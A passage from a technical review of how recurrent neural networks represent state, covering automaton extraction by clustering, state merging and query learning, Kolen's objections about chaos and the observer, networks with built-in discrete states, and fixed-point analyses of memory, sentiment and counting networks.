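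The decoders were not very accurate, and their accuracy fell as the automata grew. Nonlinear decoders did no better than linear ones, which suggests that the decoders were not too simple. Even an oversized nonlinear decoder never reached zero error on its training data. Michalenko and colleagues then tried merging automaton states. Their algorithm merges the pair that raises decoding accuracy most, retrains the decoder and repeats. They call the result an abstraction, meaning a coarser machine that accepts every string the original accepts, and possibly others.

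Merging states always makes decoding easier because the decoder has fewer labels to choose from, so they compared their merges with random ones. Theirs raised accuracy faster, and a few were usually enough for high accuracy. They also tested whether the decoder preserved the automaton's transitions. They decoded the hidden state before a symbol, applied the automaton's transition for that symbol, and compared the result with the state decoded after it. A few merges gave high scores on this test too. The first few merges were the same in networks with different numbers of hidden units, so they are unlikely to be accidents of one training run.

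The merged states usually had something in common. In a language of simple e-mail addresses, the algorithm merged two states that both read a run of letters from a to d, at different places in the address. In a language of dates, it merged states that stood for the same position in the string.

This is evidence against a one-to-one match between regions and minimal states, at least in networks trained this way. But a network that classifies every string correctly cannot merge two states of the minimal automaton. In the e-mail case, a network whose hidden state did not record the position in the address would accept some malformed addresses or reject some valid ones. So either these networks misclassified strings that were rare in their test data, or the two states remained distinct but too entangled for the decoders to separate. The failure of the oversized decoder favours the first explanation,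 and so does the training, which used only 1,000 strings per language and required only a threshold accuracy. If so, the merging reflects incomplete learning, which is consistent with the separable hidden states that Muškardin and colleagues found in well-trained networks.

Training with noise seems to have the opposite effect. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) describes networks trained with noise added to the activations of their recurrent units. From any point in a given cluster, the same input symbol takes such a network to the same next cluster. This is the central requirement of the region condition, checked on a sample of points. Every trained network could be reduced to an automaton for its language without an artificial grid. Casey's theorem gives reason to expect this, because training with noise penalises networks that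 cannot absorb errors.

### Reading the hidden states or asking for answers

*Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) introduced a method that starts with more states than it needs instead of guessing the number. The method first builds a tree with a separate state for every prefix of every string in a sample. It then merges two states if the network accepts both prefixes or rejects both, and if their hidden states point in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.99).

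If training has driven every tanh unit close to −1 or +1, the hidden states sit near the corners of a cube. With 100 units, two corners that differ in one unit have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so the 0.99 threshold merges only hidden states near the same corner.

Merrill and Tsilivis trained networks of 100 units on 100,000 strings per language, until the networks classified even longer strings perfectly. They then recovered the correct automaton for Tomita languages 1 to 6 every time, using only 300 short strings. For language 7, the automata averaged 99.6% accuracy and were exactly right in three runs out of five. On the same networks, k-means with 20 clusters did equally well on the first six languages, but on the seventh it produced a one-state machine with 57% accuracy. Both methods used hidden states from networks that made no errors, so this failure came from how k-means partitioned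 the states. The choice of threshold also matters, since for language 2 lowering it from 0.99 to 0.5 leaves a machine that accepts only the empty string.

Query learning infers an automaton from the network's answers to queries. It uses L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987, which learns an automaton by questioning a teacher. A membership query asks whether a given string is in the language. An equivalence query proposes an automaton and asks for a string on which it is wrong. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) explains that queries make learning tractable, because finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed set of labelled strings is NP-hard in general, while L* needs time polynomial in the number of states.

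Weiss and colleagues used a trained network as the teacher for the L* algorithm. Membership queries are easy to answer by running the string through the network and reading the output. Nobody can answer equivalence queries exactly, so they approximate the answer by comparing the automaton L* proposes with a second, rougher one built from a partition of the network's hidden states. The partition starts as a single cell. The method explores the two automata in parallel until one cell corresponds to two different states of the proposed automaton. It then takes a continuation that separates those two states and runs it through the network after each of the two histories. If the proposed automaton misclassifies either resulting string, that string goes back to L* as a counterexample. Otherwise, the network does answer differently after the two histories, and a classifier splits the cell in two.

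The method therefore uses hidden states only to guide its search. Every state in the final automaton is based on actual strings to which the network gave different answers, so the method is good at describing behaviour. In Marzouk's comparison, it beat k-means and the grid on speed, accuracy and exact recovery. Weiss and colleagues also used it to show that some networks that scored 100% on training and test data still misclassified other strings.

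Query learning cannot show how the network stores information. The counter from earlier, which adds up the 1s in h and computes cos(πh), never forms two clusters. Query learning would still return the two-state parity automaton, because the counter gives the same answers as that automaton. Evidence about how a network stores information has to come from methods whose results depend on how the hidden states are arranged.

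Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, intervened more directly in the network than the clustering methods do. They trained a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, to encode each hidden state in a few units that can take only the values −1, 0 and +1. They then inserted the autoencoder into the recurrent loop, so that the network had to continue from the rounded state at every step. If the network still works after this change, it did not need the information lost in rounding.

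For Tomita languages 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, a ten-unit GRU kept its perfect accuracy without retraining, and the rounded states minimised to the correct automaton. On language 5, a network with 16 three-valued units also stayed perfect, but it used 316 codes for an automaton of four states. With eight units, accuracy was 96% and the minimised machine still had 115 states. On language 6, the network itself was only 99% accurate, and the minimised machines had 11 and 12 states, although three are enough. A few errors evidently make the extracted automaton much larger than necessary, because it needs extra states to reproduce each wrong answer.

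### Continuous inputs and real words

Most of these methods need a finite alphabet. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) removed that restriction by labelling transitions with intervals of numbers. In their versions of the Tomita languages, any number from 0 to 10 represents one symbol and any negative number down to −10 represents the other. They adapted state merging to this setting, and the extracted automata agreed with the networks on every test string for all seven original languages and all seven numerical ones. For each language, the automata were the same size in both versions.

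The researcher has to specify how to divide the inputs into intervals. Each state of the automaton also has a box, a range of values for every hidden unit, that encloses the hidden states recorded for it. The boxes resemble the regions in the region condition, but the algorithm fits them to recorded hidden states and does not compute where the update sends the other points in each box.

Ginn and colleagues trained simple RNNs on real data and extracted finite-state transducers, which are automata that write output as they read. The tasks were inflecting words, turning spelling into pronunciation, and modernising historical spelling. They clustered the hidden states with k-means, took the most common transitions and split any cluster whose transitions conflicted too often. The averages below come from their accuracies for individual languages on held-out words. OSTIA is an older algorithm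 that learns transducers by merging states and uses no neural network.

| Task | Languages | Extracted transducers, mean (range) | OSTIA, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 22 | 76% (38–99%) | 16% |
| Spelling to pronunciation | 15 | 33% (6–60%) | 6% |
| Historical spelling | 7 | 51% (21–80%) | 44% |

Transducers that linguistics students wrote by hand average 90% on the same inflection data. Ginn and colleagues attribute the weak results on pronunciation partly to reading from left to right, because the sound of the c in "cat" and "cent" depends on the next letter, which the network has not yet processed.

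They conclude that their results support the view that recurrent networks are organised like finite automata. This seems too strong. To encourage finite-state behaviour, they added a training penalty that limits how far an update can stretch differences between hidden states, so the results are weak evidence about what ordinary training produces. They also scored the transducers against the correct outputs rather than the networks' outputs. For Cebuano inflection, the extracted transducer with 280 states and the handwritten one with 30 both reach 86.5% accuracy, so accuracy alone does not determine the set of states.

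### Clusters in networks that have learned nothing

Peter Tiňo, Barbara Hammer and their colleagues found that hidden states cluster by the most recent inputs even before training, provided the initial weights are small. This happens because the network is contractive, meaning each update multiplies the distance between two hidden states by at most some factor L below 1. Two strings that share their last k symbols therefore lead to hidden states no further apart than Lᵏ times the width of the hidden-state space, whatever came before. Marzouk draws the same consequence for extraction, that all histories eventually become equivalent in a contractive network.

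The hidden states of the forgetful unit from earlier, tanh(0.1h + u), form one cluster for each possible last symbol, and each cluster splits in two according to the symbol before that. The hidden state lies between 0.726 and 0.730 after 01, and between 0.790 and 0.793 after 11. These smaller clusters split again for each earlier symbol, so a clustering algorithm will find 2, 4 or 8 clean clusters depending on how many it looks for.

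Extraction works perfectly on this unit. Every 1 leads to the upper cluster and every 0 to the lower one, no transitions conflict, and small errors die out. From the first symbol on, the unit also satisfies the region condition for the automaton that remembers only the last symbol. Finding an automaton in a network is therefore a sign of learning only if it is the automaton the task requires.

Trained networks can have clusters of this sort too. Koul and colleagues also extracted machines from networks that play Atari games, and the smallest machine for Pong had three memory states, one for each action. Its score matched the network's, but each observation led to the same state regardless of the previous state, so the memory held no information beyond the current observation.

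None of the seven Tomita languages can be decided from a fixed number of final symbols. In language 1, for instance, a b at the start disqualifies a string however many a's follow. But the languages differ in how much of the automaton's state can be determined from recent input. In language 4, three of the four states record only whether the string so far ends in zero, one or two a's. An untrained network's clusters could match those states on every string that does not contain three a's in a row, so a good match on those strings is weak evidence of learning.

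Languages 5 and 6 are much better tests, because any ending is compatible with every state of the automaton. Merrill and Tsilivis recovered both automata from hidden states, and the automata remained accurate on strings of up to 50 symbols. Clustering by recent input could not have produced this result, so those networks had arranged their hidden states by the quantity the task requires. Recorded hidden states cannot show whether the networks would also return to the right cluster after a disturbance, because ordinary input strings never push a network off its usual path.

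## The objection that extracted automata come from the observer

In *Fool's Gold* (1993), Kolen makes two arguments against extracted automata. First, chaotic dynamics may make hidden states that are close together now behave differently later, so a cluster of them need not be a single machine state. Second, in an argument he developed with Jordan Pollack, the kind of machine an observer finds in a continuous system depends on how the observer divides up the system's state space. The first argument identifies a weakness in clustering, but the second is weaker when the task has already fixed the network's inputs and outputs.

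### Sensitivity to initial conditions

Kolen's example is a network of three tanh units that runs without any changing input. It outputs A when the first unit is below zero and B otherwise. He started 1,000 copies from hidden states inside a ball of radius 0.01. Every copy output A at first and B after one step, and their outputs first differed at the seventh step. By the seventeenth step their states were spreading along a two-dimensional sheet, and by the fiftieth they covered the whole attractor. The largest distance between two copies grew exponentially until the size of the attractor limited it. This separation of nearby states within a bounded region is called sensitivity to initial conditions, and it is one of the features of chaos.

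The same thing happens in a system with a single variable, which Kolen also uses:

x′ = 4x(1 − x), with output A if x is below 0.5 and B if it is above

Take one copy that starts at 0.3 and another that starts at 0.3001.

| Step | Started at 0.3 | Started at 0.3001 | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3001 | A and A |
| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0220 | A and A |
| 8 | 0.4476 | 0.4755 | A and A |
| 11 | 0.1661 | 0.0381 | A and A |
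| 12 | 0.5542 | 0.1465 | B and A |

Both copies produce ABBBAAABABAA before their outputs differ. The gap between them roughly doubles at each step, so starting them ten thousand times closer together would delay the difference by only about 13 steps.

A finer partition does not help. Suppose an observer groups all values of x that lead to the same ten outputs, counting the current one. This gives 1,024 groups. One step later, the original group determines only the first nine of the next ten outputs, again counting the current one, and the tenth can be A or B. Every group therefore leads to two groups, each equally likely in the long run. An extraction method that keeps only the most frequent transition from each group would discard about half of the transitions it sampled, however many groups it used.

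The system is deterministic, but an observer who saw only its outputs could describe them as tosses of a fair coin, using a machine with one state and two random transitions. A deterministic machine would need infinitely many states, because any two different values of x eventually give different outputs. Kolen thought it very difficult, and probably intractable, to tell a random system with few states from a deterministic one with many.

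### The rotating point

Kolen and Pollack (1993) went further in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, arguing that the observer also affects how computationally powerful a system seems. Formal language theory ranks languages by the memory needed to recognise them. A finite automaton cannot recognise strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, because it would need a separate state for every count. A machine with a stack can, by storing a symbol for each a and removing one for each b. The languages it can recognise are called context-free. Wiles, Blair and Bodén explain in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that one stack is not enough for equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, because matching the b's uses up the stored count. That language belongs to a larger class, the context-sensitive languages.

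Kolen and Pollack give the example of a point moving around a circle at constant speed. An observer looks at regular intervals and writes r if the point is in the right half and l if it is in the left half. A run of r's followed by a run of l's counts as a sentence. The point spends equal time in both halves, so the two runs differ in length by at most one.

At 50° per observation, for instance, a point that starts 5° into the right half produces rrrrllll, rrrllll, rrrllll, rrrrlll and rrrrlll, and then the sequence repeats. An automaton with 36 states can generate this sequence. A point at any fixed speed produces at most three different sentences, and a finite set of sentences is a regular language. The context-free language appears only when the observer pools sentences from many points, each slower than the last. The runs can then have any length, but the numbers of r's and l's in a sentence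 still differ by at most one.

Kolen and Pollack also built a single system with this behaviour by using a smoothed chaotic signal to vary the point's speed. In their simulation, runs of r's and l's reached hundreds of symbols and stayed nearly equal in length. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the same motion produces sentences with nearly equal numbers of r's, c's and l's, and the language becomes context-sensitive.

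Kolen and Pollack rejected the possible reply that the angle and speed together act as a stack, so that the memory is really there. A stack must let the machine add and remove symbols at will, they answered, and the rotating point cannot do this. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had argued that any open physical system can be read as any finite automaton, and the philosopher John Searle that the wall behind him must be running the word processor WordStar under a suitable reading. Kolen and Pollack went further by considering whether the observer also determines the complexity class, which neither philosopher had done.

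### How much the observer can choose

An observer has less freedom in defining the states of a trained network than those of a bicycle wheel. The researcher fixes the input symbols before training, and the network's output unit classifies each hidden state as accepting or rejecting. By the textbook definition, two hidden states are equivalent if every sequence of further inputs produces the same outputs from both. The input symbols and the output unit therefore determine which hidden states are equivalent, without any clustering.

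Kolen's chaos argument relies on this definition, which makes it hard to combine with the observers' paradox. If extraction methods can get the states wrong, there must be a fact about which states are right. The paradox is stronger when nobody has fixed the inputs and outputs. Researchers have a similar freedom when they intervene on a network and must choose which of its variables to treat as a state.

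The region condition helps here because an observer can propose any regions, but the update determines whether they work. For the chaotic map, no region with any width works. Any such region would contain two values of x that eventually give different outputs, but an automaton given the same input repeatedly can produce only one sequence of outputs from each state. The single point 0.75 does work, because it is a fixed point of the map and the output stays at B forever, but the slope there is −2, so every small error doubles at each step. For the three-unit network, the evidence that no thick region works is a simulation started from one small ball of states, which is persuasive but not a proof.

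The two halves of the circle also fail. At 50° per observation, a point at 100° stays in the right half and a point at 170° leaves it, so the half has no single next region. A finer partition into 36 arcs of 10° works at this speed, because each rotation maps every arc exactly onto another. But the arcs have no margin for error, because disturbances to the angle persist and a series of them will carry the point into the wrong arc. If the speed is not an exact fraction of a turn, no finite set of arcs works, because repeated rotation eventually takes every arc across the boundary between r and l. The memory unit tanh(2h + u) is just as continuous as the wheel, but it passes with a margin and removes small errors.

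This also narrows the chaos argument, since chaos prevents a region from being a state only when the divergence between hidden states eventually changes the output. Wiles and colleagues make the same distinction. Suppose a network has the one-unit parity memory from earlier and a second unit that follows 4x(1 − x) without affecting the memory or the output. Its hidden states diverge chaotically and never settle into tight clusters, but it still has two thick regions that satisfy the region condition, one for each sign of the memory unit. In both regions, the chaotic unit can take any value between 0 and 1.

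Casey's theorem rules out harmful divergence of this kind in a robust network. According to *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* (Blair and Pollack, 1995), Casey also showed that the grid method of Giles and colleagues extracts the right automaton from such a network if the grid is fine enough. Neither result applies to a network that has only been shown to be correct on tested strings. The choice of partition can still affect which automaton is extracted from that kind of network, and Omlin and Giles (1996) acknowledged that their clustering algorithm could extract different automata.

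Kolen soon added an objection about too much contraction rather than too much divergence. In *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* (1994), he examined the Reber grammar, a small grammar for which Cleeremans and colleagues had reported that training produced clusters corresponding to its states. He gave a two-unit network random weights and ran it on every string of the grammar with up to eight symbols. The hidden states clustered cleanly by the last two symbols, which determine the state in this grammar. The clusters therefore matched the grammar's states without any training, and a suitable output layer could label them correctly with no change to the recurrent weights.

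### Building discrete states into the network

Some researchers responded to unstable clusters by changing the network. In *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks*, Zeng, Goodman and Smyth trained networks on four Tomita languages and on a vending machine that accepts coins worth more than 30 cents in total. Clusters formed in every experiment, but in 14 of 15 trained networks they merged on sufficiently long test strings. Rounding the hidden states after training did not solve the problem. In one network, it reduced accuracy on the training strings from 100% to 85% because the clusters were not at the rounded values.

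They therefore rounded during training as well. After each update, a threshold sets every hidden unit to either 0.2 or 0.8 before its value returns to the network. Gradients cannot pass through this jump, so training uses the slope of the smooth sigmoid instead. For Tomita language 4, the trained network used six isolated points, which minimised to the correct four states. Training took about 30% more passes through the data on average, but small errors could no longer build up on long strings.

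In his comments on the journal version, *Learning finite state machines with self-clustering recurrent networks* (1993), Kolen objected that such a network clusters its states only in the way that a digital circuit does, and that efficient algorithms for learning automata, such as Angluin's, already existed. The first point is hard to dispute, because a network with four hidden units that can each take two values has at most 16 hidden states even before training.

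Das and Mozer wanted discrete states without the sudden jumps. Their system, DOLCE, assumes that the task needs a finite set of true states and that each observed hidden state is one of them corrupted by Gaussian noise. Each true state has a centre cᵢ. The system uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each true state is, given the observed hidden state h, and replaces h with the average

h̄ = Σ cᵢ P(true state i | h)

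The assumed noise falls as the training error falls, and the average moves towards a single centre. A penalty on using many centres removes unnecessary ones.

With one hidden unit and two equally likely centres at −1 and +1, the formula reduces to h̄ = tanh(h/σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. At σ = 1, an observed value of 0.3 barely changes, becoming 0.29, but at σ = 0.3 it becomes 0.997. When σ² = ½, the formula is tanh(2h), the same function the earlier memory unit uses to hold a bit. DOLCE thus supplies the error correction that ordinary training would otherwise have to find in the recurrent weights.

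Das and Mozer compared five methods on the Tomita languages, with ten networks per method and 3,000 new test strings per language. The two versions of DOLCE made fewer errors than an ordinary network, one with rounding during training, and one with clustering added after training.

Networks built like this are not evidence that ordinary training produces discrete states, because their designers built the states in. Comparisons with ordinary networks are more informative, because if those networks had already formed stable regions for every state, adding a mechanism to create them should have made little difference on long or unfamiliar strings.

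This objection matters little to an engineer who only wants an automaton. Kolen compares training a network to interior-point methods in linear programming, which reach a solution on the boundary of the feasible region by moving through its interior. Training likewise moves through a continuous space of networks towards one from which the engineer can extract an automaton.

### Networks that no finite automaton matches

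Blair and Pollack found a way to test a network without choosing clusters. They started with two sets of hidden states, those that the output unit accepts and those that it rejects. They then kept splitting any set in which a symbol took some hidden states into one set and others into another. If this process ends, each symbol takes all the reachable hidden states in a set into a single next set, and the resulting automaton agrees with the network on every string. If the network's language is not regular, the process never ends.

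The procedure always ends on a computer, because the computer can track only finitely many points. Blair and Pollack therefore ran it on two grids, of 200 × 200 and 500 × 500 points. If the network behaves like a finite automaton, the number of states should stay about the same on the finer grid; otherwise, it should keep growing. They trained networks with two hidden units on Tomita's original examples, only 15 to 24 strings per language.

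| Language and training passes | States, coarse grid | States, fine grid | States in the minimal automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, after 200 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, after 600 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| 3, after 400 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| 4, after 200 | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| 4, after 400 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5, after 800 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| 6, after 200 | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| 6, after 600 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7, after 600 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

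All these networks classified their training strings correctly. Those for languages 4 and 6 became regular with further training, but those for languages 2, 3 and 7 still had not after 10,000 passes. For language 4, the fine grid gave 2,564 states after pass 371 and four after pass 372, although the weights had moved a distance of only 0.004.

Blair and Pollack concluded that a language that is simple for an automaton need not be simple for a network. With so few examples, these networks could fit the data more easily with a non-regular language, and larger training sets might have prevented this. Merrill and Tsilivis later trained networks on far more strings and mostly extracted the correct automata, which suggests that the amount of data matters a great deal, although their networks also had many more units.

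Blair and Pollack stress that the grid test is evidence rather than proof. A growing state count could also come from a regular language whose states are too finely interleaved for either grid to separate. A coarse grid can also mislead. The network for language 5 had 21 states on the coarse grid but 7 on the finer one, and it seems to have behaved as a seven-state automaton even though its hidden states looked like scattered points with no obvious clusters. The correct automaton for language 5 has only four states, so the network had probably learned a different regular language that fitted the same 20 strings.

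Some tasks require a non-regular language. Wiles and colleagues describe networks that learn to predict strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. The hidden state moves one way during the a's and back during the b's, which they compare to winding up a spring and letting it unwind. A network that counts this way can continue to longer strings than it saw in training. By contrast, a 22-state automaton that accepts exactly the strings with up to ten a's rejects the string with eleven. The network's precision limits how far it can count, because noise gradually blurs the count. The chance of an error therefore rises with the length of the string instead of jumping at a fixed point.

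## Fixed points, attractors and recovery from perturbation

Whether a network recovers from a perturbation depends on how it updates hidden states that ordinary strings never reach. Researchers can study this by locating the fixed points of the update and calculating whether small deviations from them grow or shrink, or by perturbing the hidden state and continuing to run the network.

### Searching for fixed points

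Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, turned the search for fixed points into an optimisation problem. Their networks run in continuous time, but the method works equally well for networks that update in steps. If F is the update under some constant input, the quantity to minimise is

q(h) = ½ |F(h) − h|²

which is half the squared distance that the hidden state h moves in one step. It is zero at fixed points and nowhere else. The procedure is as follows:

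1. Choose a constant input, usually zero.
2. Run the network on its task and pick many hidden states from these runs as starting points.
3. From each starting point, adjust h to reduce q, leaving the weights alone.
4. Keep the points where q reaches zero, and also the slow points, where q is very small.
5. At each point, compute the matrix of derivatives of F and its eigenvalues.

Each eigenvalue gives the factor by which a small difference in one direction changes per step. If every eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1, the fixed point is attracting. If some are above 1 and others below, it is a saddle. A magnitude very close to 1 means that the network preserves differences in that direction, so it can store a quantity there. (In continuous time, the sign of the eigenvalue's real part plays the same role.)

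Running the network would find the attractors but miss saddles and other unstable fixed points. For example, the one-unit memory h′ = tanh(2h) has attracting fixed points at about ±0.958 and an unstable one at 0. If the unit starts at 0.3, it moves to 0.958. A search that starts at 0.3 and gradually reduces q, which measures how far the state moves in one step, ends at 0 because q falls in that direction. The same search started at 0.5 ends at 0.958. The fixed points found therefore depend on where the searches start, and no number of starting points guarantees a complete list.

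A search can also stop where there is no fixed point. Suppose the same unit receives a constant input of −0.55, so that h′ = tanh(2h − 0.55). This is just past the value at which the upper two fixed points disappear, leaving only a negative one. But near 0.7 the hidden state still moves by less than 0.01 per step. Sussillo and Barak call such a place a ghost of a fixed point. If the hidden state starts at 0.9, it stays positive for 24 steps and turns negative on the 25th, so in a 20-step test the unit would appear to store a positive value stably.

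### Eight memories and the saddles between them

Sussillo and Barak's main example is a network of 1,000 units that stores three bits. Each of its three inputs is zero except for brief pulses of +1 or −1 at random times. Each of the three outputs must show the sign of the last pulse on its own input and ignore the other two inputs. The three bits have eight possible combinations, and the network's design includes no dedicated storage for them.

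The search started from 600 points and found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each memory content. Two had four unstable directions each and no obvious use. The remaining 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. When the network started just to either side of one of these saddles, it moved to one of two attractors.

To test whether the network uses the saddles, Sussillo and Barak varied the size of a pulse that should flip the first bit from −1 to +1. As they raised it from 0 towards 1, the hidden state came closer to a saddle before returning to its original attractor, until a large enough pulse carried it across to the new one. The saddle thus lies on the boundary between two basins of attraction, and the hidden state must cross that boundary to flip the bit. The network has 16 saddles, but the task needs only 12, one for each pair of memories that differ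 in one bit. Some pairs of attractors therefore have more than one saddle between them.

This is strong evidence for discrete states, because the update itself determines the attractors and nobody had to choose a partition. The attractors' basins provide thick regions in which small errors are corrected. The result also fits the earlier theorems on automaton states with loops, since every memory content must stay unchanged while no pulse arrives. The fixed points cannot establish that each pulse takes the whole of one region into the correct next one, which the region condition also requires. Sussillo and Barak traced paths for the 24 possible one-bit changes, but these are only a sample of the paths that start in each region.

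Tiňo, Horne and Giles (2001) mention earlier suggestions that saddles may help a working memory that must hold information for a long time and still change quickly. A saddle attracts from most directions, so many different disturbed states pass close to it and then leave by one of two routes.

### Memories that vary continuously

The same method finds a quite different structure when a task requires real numbers. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 100 units to output the average of the last two pulses, which could be any size, so the network had to remember two numbers. Its slow points formed a two-dimensional sheet. At each point, two eigenvalues corresponded to almost no change and all the others to rapid decay, as in a two-dimensional version of a line attractor.

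Only two points on the sheet were true fixed points. Everywhere else the hidden state drifted, but so slowly that it took a 1,000-second simulation to see where it went, while a trial lasted about 30 seconds. The network would eventually have lost the two numbers it was storing. The sheet was also less fragile than one might expect of a perfect integrator. When Sussillo and Barak added random noise to the recurrent weights, the output drifted more and the hidden state moved faster at every slow point, but the sheet stayed in roughly the same place and the mean squared error stayed below 0.01 on average.

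In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) found a similar structure in networks trained to read real reviews word by word and classify them as positive or negative. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three dimensions captured about 90% of the variation in the hidden states. With the input set to zero, the search returned about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a curve. Words such as "amazing" pushed the hidden state towards one end, words such as "horrible" pushed it towards the other, and neutral words had little effect.

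The eigenvalues show how long the effect of each push lasts. An eigenvalue λ corresponds to a time constant of 1/|ln|λ|| words, after which the effect has shrunk to about 37% of its original size. The slowest direction, which ran along the curve, had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had about 100. By the end of an average review of about 175 words, the effect of a push at the beginning would keep about 84% of its size in the slowest direction and about 17% in the next two.

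The 500 points are samples from a curve rather than 500 separate states, and a search with more starting points would presumably return more of them. The threshold for accepting a point allowed a typical unit to move by up to 0.0001 per step, which adds up to less than 0.02 over an average review if the drift keeps its speed and direction. A true line of fixed points and a row of closely packed weak attractors would both pass this test. The difference hardly matters for reading reviews, since the network stores a graded score in either case.

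Maheswaranathan and colleagues found approximate line attractors in nearly all the networks they trained, which covered four architectures and three datasets. One exception was a simple RNN trained on Yelp reviews, which had an unstable oscillation. The line attractor does not explain everything these networks do, because adding up positive and negative words ignores word order and so cannot handle "not bad". The LSTM was also somewhat more accurate on Yelp than a model that only counts words (95.1% against 93.4%).

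*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studied a GRU trained on an artificial task in which "not" reverses the meaning of the next four words and "extremely" strengthens only the next one. The GRU again had a line of slow points, along with faster-decaying directions that matched the two words' short effects. It therefore kept its running sentiment score on the line and handled context through temporary movements away from it.

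Linearizing a network around its fixed points only approximates its dynamics. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues took an LSTM trained to classify reviews and replaced its update with the linear approximation at the nearest fixed point, the error after one step was about 10%. The errors built up over a whole review, and the approximation classified much worse than the LSTM. A linear model trained directly on the reviews was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the task itself did not require much nonlinearity.

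### More clusters than attractors

Classification sometimes produces separate fixed points instead of a continuous line or sheet. In *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) trained small networks to sort requests to a voice assistant into seven intents, such as playing music or asking about the weather. A search for fixed points, started from more than 25,000 hidden states with the input set to zero, found separate stable points and saddles. The networks often used fewer than six dimensions, although earlier work on text classification had suggested that the hidden states would occupy a continuous space with one dimension fewer than the number of classes.

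| Network | Stable points | Saddles with one unstable direction | Saddles with more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RNN, 10 units | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Simple RNN, 16 units | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GRU, 10 units | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GRU, 16 units | 3 | 3 | 1 |

At the end of a sentence, the hidden states formed seven well-separated clusters, one for each intent. None of these networks has seven stable points, so some intents have a cluster but no attractor of their own, even though Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues describe the stable points as centres of the regions for the intents.

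A likely explanation is that the task doesn't require these networks to hold an answer. The output layer reads the hidden state once, after the last word, so the state only has to be in the right region at that moment. If the network keeps running with no input, states from several clusters may drift to the same attractor. In the three-bit task, by contrast, the network had to keep its answer until the next pulse, whenever that came. Clusters at the end of a sentence are therefore poor evidence of stable states, even when they match the classes perfectly.

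### Counting on the way to a fixed point

Networks that learn to predict strings of a's followed by the same number of b's use fixed points in another way. Wiles and Elman (1995), in *Learning to count without a counter*, trained networks with two hidden units on this task. Both units oscillated, although Wiles and Elman had expected one to act as a counter, with an activation that rises at each a.

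Wiles and colleagues explain the mechanism with a network that processes eight a's and eight b's. The update for a has an attracting fixed point at (0.44, 0.03), with an eigenvalue of −0.775. Each a moves the hidden state to the other side of this point, at about 78% of its previous distance. The first b takes the hidden state close to a different fixed point, at (0.05, 0.41), which repels it with an eigenvalue of −1.36. Each further b multiplies the hidden state's distance from this second point by about 1.36. Since 0.775 × 1.36 is about 1.05, each b roughly undoes one a. After the last b, the hidden state is far enough from the second point to cross the output layer's threshold, and the network predicts the a that begins the next string.

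The network stores the number of a's in the remaining distance between its state and the fixed point. If each a shrinks that distance by exactly the same factor, 36% of the original distance is left after four a's, 13% after eight and 5% after twelve. If the network reached the fixed point, it would lose the count. The attractor is therefore not a state of the computation, and a list of this network's fixed points would contain no information about the different counts it can hold.

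The precision required therefore grows quickly with the count. The hidden state alternates between two sides of the fixed point, so it returns to the same side every two a's. Its positions after 15 and 17 a's differ by less than a hundredth of the initial distance. Contraction corrects errors in the three-bit memory, but here it gradually erases the count.

In *Learning to predict a context-free language*, Bodén, Wiles and colleagues examined about 200 sets of weights saved from networks that had learned the task. All of them used this oscillating solution, with one unit converging during the a's and the other diverging during the b's. Only about 60% of networks learned the task with the best training settings, and about 20% did on average.

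One reason is that the eigenvalues have to be close to −1. If they are far from it, the distance shrinks too quickly for the network to count high. But −1 is also the value at which a fixed point changes from attracting to repelling, so a small change in the weights can destroy the solution. Bodén and colleagues found that the training gradients were very irregular near −1. Wiles and Elman had seen the consequences in their 20 networks. After two million training symbols, four could handle strings with up to 12 a's, and one of these could handle 18. After another million, none could go beyond 11.

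In *A recurrent neural network that learns to count* (1999), Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman showed that a simple recurrent network can process this language by counting up and down. Rodriguez and Wiles add that a saddle point guides the switch from the first half of a string to the second. The later *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting* extends the result to tasks in which networks also copy and store counts.

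Wiles and colleagues describe networks that process strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's. During the b's, the hidden state moves away from a fixed point in one direction, which counts down the a's, and converges in another, which counts up the b's so that the network can later match the c's. They also mention a network that handled up to 49 a's followed by 49 b's. An automaton with about 100 states could describe that network over this range, but the matched rates of movement around two fixed points give a shorter description.

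### Inputs that change

A fixed point is defined only for a particular constant input, so searching with zero input can mislead if the network never receives that input. The parity unit from earlier, h′ = tanh(2sh), is an example. With s = 0, every hidden state goes to 0 in one step, so a search would find a single attractor and no memory. With s = −1, the input for the symbol 1, the only fixed point is 0, which is unstable, and the unit instead stores its bit in the cycle between −0.958 and +0.958. Finding this cycle requires a search for fixed points of the map that applies the update twice.

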